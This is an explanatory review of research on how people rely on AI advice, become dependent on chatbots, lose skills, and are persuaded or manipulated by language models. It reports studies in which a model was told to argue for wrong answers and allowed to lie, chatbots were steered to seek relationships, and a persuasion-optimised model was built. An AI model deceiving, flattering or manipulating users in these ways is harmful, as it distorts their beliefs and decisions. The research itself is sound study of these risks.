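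Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. People have to study the explanations in the proxy task, but when they have a decision to make, they can skip them and accept the recommendation. When the researchers asked 11 more people to think aloud during the real task, most preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task. Describing their reasoning may have made them reason more carefully.

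The experiment shows that higher trust ratings can go with worse decisions when the AI is wrong, and those cases matter most for safety. It doesn't show that people do worse overall with systems they trust, because the differences in trust were small and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations.

For language models, stated trust predicts reliance, but only moderately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust ratings and how often they followed the AI's recommendation. Trust therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in reliance (the square of the correlation). People who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

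A warning can also lower trust ratings without an obvious effect on decisions. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who read about the risks of using language models for health information reported less trust in them. But they felt about as confident in deciding when to use one as people who got no warning, with averages of 3.85 and 3.97 out of 5. This confidence rating is also a self-report, so it doesn't show whether the warning changed what anyone would do.

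### Two rates of appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The simplest way to measure this is to count how often people do each, but the count doesn't separate people the AI persuaded from people who already agreed with it. If a person and the AI both start with the same wrong answer, the person's final mistake counts as over-reliance even though the AI did not change their mind.

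Schemmer and colleagues proposed a measure in 2023 that avoids this problem, and Raees and Papangelis found it in 10 of the 22 papers they reviewed. It uses only cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI ÷ cases where only the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times the person holds firm ÷ cases where only the person was right

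Suppose a person answers 100 two-option questions, sees the AI's answers and then decides:

| Right at first | Cases | What the person does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | Keeps the answer | 50 |
| Only the AI | 30 | Switches in 24 | 24 |
| Only the person | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8, and relative self-reliance is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. Final accuracy is 78%, compared with 60% for the person alone and 80% for the AI alone. Someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would reach 90%.

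The simpler count would make over-reliance look worse. The AI is wrong in 20 cases, and the person ends up with its answer in 16 of them, or 80%. But in ten of those 16, the person had already chosen the same wrong answer. The person switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in only six of the ten cases where they had started with the right answer, or 60%.

The two rates also show whether the person can tell good advice from bad. This person switches in 30 of the 40 disagreements. If they switched equally often but at random, the rates would be 0.75 and 0.25, and accuracy would be 75%. Random switching always gives rates that add up to 1. The actual rates add up to 1.2, so the person has some ability to recognise good advice, which raises accuracy by three percentage points.

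This is still not enough to beat the AI's accuracy. Always accepting the AI's answer would give a relative AI reliance of 1, a relative self-reliance of 0 and an accuracy of 80%. Cases where only the AI is right are three times as common as cases where only the person is right, so raising relative AI reliance by 0.1 adds three percentage points of accuracy, while the same rise in relative self-reliance adds one. To judge whether someone relies on the AI well, researchers therefore need both rates and the number of cases behind each, not just one rate or a plain average of the two.

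### Explanations, sources and signs of doubt

Language models usually explain their answers, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions, each with a prepared answer from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, and each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

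| Theta's reply | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, raising agreement when Theta was right and lowering it by ten points when it was wrong. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of that drop. When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.

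An explanation can also reveal a mistake. Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million of the continent's 430 million, or about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the lower agreement.

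Explanations had a similar effect in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). They raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not significantly change how often people overruled wrong advice (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them). The study's overall measure of appropriate reliance improved, but explanations may just have made people accept more advice in general, which raises such a score when most of the advice is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes many earlier experiments in which explanations failed to produce appropriate reliance, and some in which they made it worse.

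A model can also express doubt, but the effect depends on how it does so. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. Each of the others saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words the model was least certain about.

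The shaded words made people agree with the model more, although the shading was meant to mark doubt. The single score and the diagram did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People with the diagram also did fewer web searches and opened fewer links; they may have relied on the scores instead of checking for themselves. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

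The wording of an uncertainty statement can also affect how much people rely on an AI's answers. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. A developer therefore can't assume that a more honest display of uncertainty will make users more careful, and has to test the display with people.

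### Trust after several conversations

Most experiments measure reliance on separate questions, while people who use a chatbot every day have time to learn how good it is. Jones, Wong and colleagues studied whether people do learn this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). University students answered 30 reasoning questions with two options each, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which has since been withdrawn. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie.

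In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer, on a question the student had felt unsure about. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in one experiment but not in another.

| Model's record in the first four conversations | Students who adopted its fifth answer, with feedback | Without feedback |
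|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students who got feedback relied less on a model that had misled them, although most still followed it. Students without feedback were just as likely to follow a model that had been wrong four times as one that had been right four times. However, when they rated how often the model was wrong on a seven-point scale, they gave 3.0 to the one that was always right and 4.0 to the one that was always wrong. A researcher using only a questionnaire would have had evidence that these students had learned something about the model, but any such learning did not affect whether they followed it.

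Students relied heavily on the model from the start, though Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary until it proved itself. The students' reliance fell only when feedback exposed mistakes. A single-session study may therefore overestimate long-term reliance where errors soon come to light, as in programming, but not where they stay hidden.

In the last question of a third experiment, with 420 students, the model argued against a correct answer about which students were, on average, 95% confident. Among students given feedback, 21% changed their minds when the model had always been wrong before, and 67% did when it had always been right. Students had good reason to trust the model more when it had been right, but that trust also made them more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Fluent argument also made a difference. Across all conditions, 42% of students were persuaded by a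 conversation, compared with 17% who were persuaded by a bare statement of the supposedly correct answer.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary chatbots, which nobody has instructed to argue for wrong answers. The researchers also told the students not to look anything up, and excluded those who said they had. The comparison between feedback and no feedback is more informative, because people often ask for advice about careers, diets or relationships and find out late, or never, whether it was good.

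### What the rates leave out

To calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, researchers need to know what each person would have answered alone, so they ask for an answer before showing the AI's. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this method. But committing to an answer first changes how people treat the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made the best decisions when they had to make their own judgement first. Most chatbot users don't do this, so the experiments may make their reliance look more careful than it is.

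The change is not necessarily an improvement. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that techniques which force people to think can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. In the example of 100 questions, giving a first answer might make the person keep their answer more often, both when they are right and when they are wrong. Researchers can avoid the problem by having a separate group answer without AI. This shows how often people get each question right on their own, but not which people answered wrongly because of the AI.

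Calculating these rates also means treating each answer as either right or wrong, and each person as either accepting it or not. A chatbot's reply about a rash may contain a correct diagnosis, the wrong dose of a cream and sensible advice to see a doctor within a week. A user who buys the cream, ignores the dose and never sees the doctor has followed part of the reply. Researchers can score each claim separately, but then they have to decide how much each one matters. For personal and moral advice, there may be no single correct answer, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) observes, and without one neither rate can be calculated.

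Finally, the rates count every accepted mistake as a failure, even when checking would have taken more time than avoiding the mistake was worth. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When people opened one, 60.1% of their answers were right, compared with 49.2% when they had sources but left them closed. They also took 2.11 minutes per question instead of 1.08. If checking caused both differences, each additional right answer took more than nine extra minutes. Everyone received the same $3.75, so ignoring the sources was reasonable for someone who wanted to finish.

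Users have less reason to check an AI's answers as it becomes more accurate. If a model is right 95% of the time and a two-minute check catches every error, a user spends an average of 40 minutes checking for each error they find. That is well worth it for the dose of a medicine but not for a pub quiz. To judge whether someone relies too much on a model, researchers need to know how long a check takes and how much harm a mistake would do, as well as how often the person is wrong. Over months, they also need to account for any skill that people lose when they stop working out answers for themselves.

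## How can dependence on AI be measured?

A researcher can observe reliance on an AI system in a single session, but observing dependence takes longer. Dependence has several forms, and each needs its own evidence.

People who are emotionally dependent on an AI system need it for comfort or company. They feel distress when they lose access, or they try to cut down and fail. People who depend on it for decisions hand over choices they used to make themselves, and when the system is unavailable they put those choices off or make them badly. People who have lost skills perform worse without the system than they would if they had never used it, though they may not miss the system or notice the loss.

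Heavy use alone does not mean that someone is dependent on AI. A translator may work with a chatbot for eight hours a day, forget about it every weekend and still translate just as well without it. Someone else may talk to it for ten minutes a night and be unable to sleep when it is offline. Companies can easily record hours of use, but a ranking based on hours would wrongly place the translator as the more dependent of the two.

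### A month with ChatGPT

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a randomised trial alongside a study of how people ordinarily use ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports on both, and a companion paper (Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial more fully. Trial participants received a ChatGPT account and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Those who finished earned $100.

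The researchers randomly assigned each person a form of the chatbot and a type of daily task. Some people could only type. The others could also talk to the chatbot, which had either an engaging personality or a more distant, professional one. A third of the participants had personal tasks, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, a third had practical tasks, such as learning to budget, and the rest could talk about whatever they liked. This made nine groups, with about 109 people in each by the end.

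Questionnaires measured four outcomes:

| Outcome | Scale | First measured |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | At the start |
| Socialising with other people | 0–5 | At the start |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1–5 | After one week |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | After one week |

On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks, but socialised less. The trial can't show whether using a chatbot caused either change, because every group used one. The time of year might have affected both. Phang and colleagues say that if they ran the trial again, they would add people who didn't use a chatbot.

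The comparison between groups is more informative. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either the neutral or the engaging voice reported less loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use than people who typed. But people who used the neutral voice for longer socialised less and reported more problematic use than those who typed. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones, and these differences faded with longer use. Among people who started with high dependence scores, the engaging voice was associated with better outcomes than text, although one might expect it to be the riskiest.

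Adjusting for time makes these results less reliable, because participants decided how long to talk after they knew which chatbot they had. If an engaging voice leads hesitant people to talk for longer, then voice users and text users who spent equal time differ in other ways, and the comparison loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

Dropout is another problem, since only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited (39%) completed the trial. If people who disliked their growing attachment to the chatbot left early, the final questionnaires would understate dependence. If people with few other commitments were more likely to stay, the sample would be lonelier than the public. The trial also first measured dependence after a week of use, so it would have missed any rise during that week.

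### Time spent and loneliness

Participants who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier and socialised less. The heaviest tenth of users also reported increases in emotional dependence and problematic use. Although these findings come from a randomised trial, they are only correlations, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the required 140 minutes over the month.

How much people socialise probably has some effect on how much they use the chatbot. Participants who socialised less at the start went on to use it slightly more, with a correlation of −0.09. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's starting levels and still found that longer use predicted less socialising. But this adjustment can't account for what happened to people during the month.

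Suppose the chatbot has no effect on anyone, but one participant in ten goes through a break-up in the second week, starts talking to the chatbot for half an hour a day instead of five minutes, and finishes the month one point lonelier. The heaviest tenth of users will then be a point lonelier than everyone else, even after researchers adjust for how lonely they were at the start.

The link is also fairly weak. Time spent had a correlation of −0.217 with the change in socialising, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. To find out whether longer use causes loneliness, researchers would have to assign how long each person uses a chatbot, for instance five minutes a day for some, an hour for others and none for the rest.

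The same project shows how badly self-selection can mislead. Before the trial, OpenAI ran automated classifiers on almost 400,000 conversations to detect emotional content, such as a user seeking support or a model using a pet name. Most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to use voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice users had more emotional conversations. People who want such conversations seem to choose voice, so someone who had only the earlier records might have concluded that voice draws people into emotional relationships.

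### Averages and addiction scales

In the study of ordinary use, OpenAI ran its classifiers on more than three million conversations and received 4,076 survey responses. It looked especially closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most of whom almost never triggered most of the classifiers. Among the top tenth, emotional content appeared regularly, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, some users' conversations became more emotional and others' less so, but OpenAI could not tell from the records whether the model or something else in their lives caused the change.

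This uneven pattern makes averages hard to interpret. If the average score on a five-point dependence scale rises by 0.1, everyone's score may have risen by 0.1, which hardly matters, or 5% of people may have risen by two points while the rest stayed the same, which could mean serious trouble for that 5%. Researchers need to report how many people changed a lot, but at that rate a trial with 109 people per group would contain only five or six such cases in each group.

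The idea of "problematic use" comes from research on addictive behaviour, including compulsive internet use and gaming. Questionnaires typically ask whether people think about the activity when they are doing something else, feel bad when they can't do it, or have tried and failed to cut back. The answers are harder to interpret for AI than for gambling, because some people need AI for work. A programmer may think about a chatbot all day because it is part of the job, and be upset by an outage because a deadline is near. A high score is therefore better evidence of dependence if the person also reports harm, such as lost sleep or neglected friends, and wants to stop.

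### Liking a chatbot and wanting more of it

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two normally go together, but people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots that try to befriend their users can have this effect.

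The researchers, from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, altered Llama 3.1 70B with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. At positive strengths, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and acted as though it cared about the relationship. At negative strengths, it was cold and formal. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions, with strengths from −1 to +1, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or government policy. The completion rate was 89%, much higher than in the ChatGPT trial. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

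At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the cold ones. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to four points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than before and the cold ones more engaging. Their attachment grew, though, as measured by weekly ratings of how sad they felt when conversations ended. These ratings were about six points higher for the relationship-seeking versions and rose over the month, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. People who had used the relationship-seeking versions were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in future.

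People miss their friends, so missing something is not in itself a sign of dependence. Kirk and colleagues point out that in a healthy friendship, novelty fades while the sense of mutual understanding deepens. But in their trial, people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed.

The researchers also tried to measure attachment by what people did. At the end, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. The odds of choosing this were about twice as high as in the trial with a single conversation, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials. Overall, the relationship-seeking versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones. Saying goodbye also takes little effort, so it is weak evidence that someone would struggle to stop using the AI.

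To look at individuals, Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The study describes the 23.0% of people who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency formation, but this does not mean that the chatbots made 23% of people dependent. Everyone falls into one of four groups, and about a quarter would land in this one if their ratings merely drifted at random. The group also includes users of the cold versions of the chatbots.

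The difference between the randomly assigned versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern. The difference was larger, one in every 11, between people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking version and people who discussed policy with a cold one.

These conversations improved people's mood briefly, but the friendly versions did no more for their emotional or social health over the month than the cold ones. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial rules out all but a very small average benefit or harm. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy. A comparison with the single-conversation trial suggests that the policy group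 had improved and the personal group had stayed the same.

The pattern also differs from addiction in how dose affects it. Attachment was strongest at a moderate strength of 0.5, and the most effusive version put people off. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 had a strength of 0.28 on the same scale. Because the trial fixed how often people talked, it could not show whether anyone would have found it hard to cut down. To test this directly, researchers could ask randomly chosen regular users to stop for a week, then compare their distress, sleep and social contact with those of users who carried on. They would need to exclude people in crisis, who may be the most dependent. Outages could provide similar evidence without an experiment, since users don't choose when they happen.

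### Can chatbots relieve loneliness?

Some attachment to an AI companion might be acceptable if using it regularly made people less lonely. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports such a benefit from Replika, an app marketed as a friend who always listens. Judging whether the benefit lasts, and whether something else would have worked better, requires suitable comparisons.

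In a 2026 trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues, first-year college students texted every day with either a randomly chosen student or a chatbot designed to behave like an ideal friend. Fortune (2026) reports that loneliness fell among students paired with a person but not among those paired with the chatbot, and 404 Media reports that only contact with a person had a significant effect. The chatbot didn't make these students lonelier, but time spent on it may have replaced something more useful.

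The same laboratory surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year and found that people who reported more chatbot use also reported more loneliness. Repeated surveys can show which of the two tends to rise first. But participants still choose how much they use chatbots, so events such as a break-up or a move to a new city could increase both.

### Taking the tool away

Researchers can measure skill more directly than attachment because they can test it. In a withdrawal study, they randomly assign people to practise with or without AI, then take the AI away and test everyone. The effect on skill is the difference between the two groups' scores.

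The comparison group matters because people who practise with AI can improve and still learn less than they would have alone. Suppose that two randomly assigned groups both score 60 before practice. Afterwards, tested without help, people who practised with AI score 63 and people who practised alone score 70. A study that followed only the AI group would report a gain of three points. The randomised comparison shows that this gain is seven points smaller than it would have been if they had practised alone.

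*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) used this design at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with an ordinary version of GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and some without AI.

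KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary version of ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but then scored 17% lower on a test taken without it. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI. A school that looked only at practice results would have judged both versions a great success. Asking the students would not have corrected this mistake because, according to Knowledge at Wharton, those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

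Later experiments have had mixed results. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports trials of mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension in which people did better with AI, then worse once it was gone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several other studies that randomly assigned access:

| Study | Participants | Result without AI |
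|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | School students | 17% lower |
| Shen and Tamkin | Software engineers learning a new library | 17% lower |
| Liu | 1,222 people in several trials | 0.42 standard deviations lower |
| Fan and colleagues | 117 people writing essays | No detectable difference in knowledge gained |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 people taking a supervised test | 0.27 standard deviations higher |

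A fall of 0.42 standard deviations means that the average person who had used AI scored below about two thirds of the comparison group. Contractor and Reyes found a smaller gain, most of which remained a week later. AI can therefore improve or weaken what people can do alone.

How people use the tool may explain the difference. Contractor and Reyes found gains mainly among people who asked for explanations, while Liu found losses mainly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. But participants chose how to use the AI, and people who ask for explanations may already be more interested in learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar limitation. People who requested help with logic puzzles did worse after the help ended, but people who find puzzles hard have more reason to request help. The Turkish trial provides stronger evidence because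 it assigned the hint-giving version at random.

#### What else could lower the score?

A low score after students lose access to AI can reflect the change in conditions rather than low skill. Students who practised alone had already worked under test conditions, while those who practised with ChatGPT had to adjust to working without it. If the adjustment takes only a session or two, the gap would narrow on a second unaided test.

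Effort can affect the result too. In Liu's trials, people who had lost access to AI were also more likely to give up. Someone who gives up on a problem may still be able to solve it. Paying people for correct answers would help separate ability from willingness. Giving up could itself be a harmful effect, as Liu argues, because people need persistence to learn.

Contests that ban AI offer a natural version of the withdrawal test, but the contestants are not typical. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers, and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly. Among recent entrants to an elite university contest, those who had shifted towards AI tended to perform better without it. Programmers must be skilled to qualify, so the contest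 probably admits those who learned from AI and excludes those who let it do their practice for them. A study of contestants alone would make AI look better for skill than it is.

#### Colonoscopy with and without AI

There is less evidence that people lose established skills by using AI than that they fail to learn new ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured whether doctors' skills had declined after using AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They counted how often 19 experienced doctors, working without the software, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

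The rate was 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced the software and 22.4% in the three months after. This drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for other recorded factors.

However, the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. If doctors tended to use the software for patients they considered high-risk, the unaided procedures in the second period would have included fewer patients with adenomas to find. The season or a change in workload could also have contributed to the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused it. A later study by Okumura and colleagues provides evidence against a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*,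 an editorial on that study, calls the result a reassuring signal.

A stronger trial would introduce the software at some centres, chosen at random, months before others and have every doctor do some procedures without it throughout. Researchers would also randomly choose which patients had the unaided procedures.

### Handing over decisions

Dependence on AI for decisions is the hardest form to test because personal decisions usually have no known right answer, so researchers have looked at what people ask instead. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which gave them access to records that outsiders rarely see.

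Researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their own values. One Claude model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work. A stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of risk. For actions, asking whether to send a message now would be rated mild, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life would be rated severe. The stronger model also rated signs of dependence, such as being unable to function without the AI, and some people asked the AI whether to shower or eat first.

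Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations. Rates varied greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up around 40% of all use, which is further evidence that the amount of use is a poor measure of dependence. Even a rare problem can affect many people, since 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000 conversations.

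The exact rates are uncertain, and Sharma and colleagues say that their figures are not precise estimates. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is an easy standard on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". When a problem is this rare, a few mistakes can also greatly change the measured rate. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%.

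They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with at least a moderate risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, which fits the earlier evidence that people approve of flattering advice. Approval was also above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, but well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values, often by saying they regretted it. The ratings covered whole conversations, so they can't show whether users liked the risky part or would have preferred a more cautious reply.

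Among conversations that users rated, risky ones became more common over the year to late 2025. The increase might come from changes in the models, but different people may also have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss their problems.

#### What happens after the conversation

Chat records seldom show what users do next, but in a few cases users came back and reported what they had done. Some said they had sent a message written by the AI and regretted it at once because it didn't sound like them. The researchers found signs in 0.018% of conversations that users had acted against their own values, and in 0.048% that they had adopted false beliefs. These are probably underestimates, since most people have no reason to return and report a regret, and people who still hold a false belief don't regret it.

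The researchers also studied each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether a person who asked for help with every message to a new partner had done so for one anxious week or for a year. They also could not tell whether the person was able to write such messages alone. To establish dependence, researchers would need to follow consenting users over time and ask a random subset to go without AI for a while. They could then record how long people took to make ordinary decisions, how many they put off, and whether they were still content with their choices a month later.

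### When is dependence a problem?

Losing a skill may be sensible if a good tool replaces it. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They see no loss of control in this, because the person still gets where they want to go. They also do not count deference as harmful in itself, since children defer to parents and patients to doctors.

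Colonoscopy shows how to weigh such an exchange. *Colorectal Cancer*, a review, cites 28 randomised trials in which detection software raised the adenoma detection rate by 20% in relative terms while it was in use. Applied to the Polish doctors' original 28.4%, that would give about 34.1%. If working with the software also reduced their unaided rate to 22.4%, the clinics would find more adenomas overall as long as they used it in more than about 51% of procedures:

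(28.4 − 22.4) ÷ (34.1 − 22.4) ≈ 0.51

Both figures may be wrong for a particular clinic. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* notes that studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on the gains seen in trials. If the gain is smaller, clinics would have to use the software more often to benefit overall. At a gain of 5%, the required share rises to about 81%.

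The same reasoning does not justify the loss in the Turkish classrooms. A school sets practice problems so that students learn to solve them, and has no use for the extra correct answers. The calculation for colonoscopy is also incomplete, because a doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas is less likely to notice one that the software has missed.

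## How can manipulation by AI be measured?

Researchers can measure a change of belief by asking the same question before and after a conversation, but to measure manipulation they also have to find out how the change came about. Suppose two people talk to a chatbot about a vaccination policy, and both move from 40 to 70 on a 100-point scale of support. The chatbot gave one of them an accurate summary of clinical trials and the other an invented story about a dead child. A questionnaire would record the same change for both, although the chatbot manipulated only the second person.

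### What separates manipulation from persuasion?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about its goal, and succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation. Coercion is different because it takes options away.

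The Google DeepMind researchers distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm lies in how the influence works, so on their definition every attempt at manipulation causes it, even one that fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the person changes their mind or behaviour and is worse off as a result. Either can occur without the other. A chatbot that exaggerates the risk of cancer to frighten a smoker into quitting causes process harm, though the outcome is good. A customer may also end up poorer after a chatbot explains an investment honestly, without manipulation.

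This distinction reflects a dispute among philosophers about what makes influence manipulative. Robert Noggle holds that a manipulator induces a false belief, a misplaced fear or some other faulty mental state in the target. Anne Barnhill gives weight to whether the influence goes against the target's interests. Daniel Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. Michael Klenk argues that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless, because the manipulator does not care whether the target gets good reasons.

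Each account of manipulation requires a different test. If manipulation must be hidden, evaluators should check whether users know what the chatbot is steering them toward. If it must go against people's interests, evaluators have to decide what those interests are. On Klenk's account, a model trained to produce whatever changes minds would be manipulative even when its claims were true. His account also does not require an intention to mislead, which is hard to establish for a language model.

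### A persuasion experiment, step by step

Experiments on persuasion measure outcomes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three of the largest, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The journal *Science* later published the work. The procedure was roughly as follows:

1. A participant reads a political statement and rates their agreement from 0 to 100.
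2. A computer randomly assigns the participant to a persuasive conversation or to a control group that has none.
3. In the persuasion group, a model argues for the statement for two to ten turns. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.
4. Both groups rate the statement again.
5. In one of the experiments, participants rated it once more a month later.

The effect can be calculated as a difference in differences, which is the change in the persuasion group minus the change in the control group. Suppose the average ratings are:

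| | Before | After | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion group | 44 | 56 | 50 |
| Control group | 45 | 47 | 47 |

The immediate effect is (56 − 44) − (47 − 45), or 10 points. A month later it is (50 − 44) − (47 − 45), or 4 points, so 40% of the effect remains. Without a control group, the researchers would have credited the conversation with an immediate effect of 12 points. Two of those points came from something else, such as the day's news or answering the same question twice.

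Hackenburg and colleagues used a close relative of this calculation. They compared the two groups' final ratings and adjusted for the starting ones:

effect = (56 − 47) − *b* × (44 − 45)

where *b* is how strongly a person's first rating predicts their second. If *b* is 1, this is the difference in differences. If *b* is 0.8, the effect is 9.8 points. In large randomised groups the starting averages are almost equal, so the two methods give nearly the same answer, but the adjusted one is usually more precise.

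A control group can't rule out that people in the persuasion group changed their answers just to be polite. A follow-up months later helps, because few people would keep up a polite answer for that long.

### What makes a model persuasive?

In the 2025 experiments, conversation with an AI model changed people's opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

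Training and instructions mattered more than size. Across models, using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained the later one differently after the initial stage. The researchers also built a second model that scored at least 12 possible replies at each turn and chose the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o.

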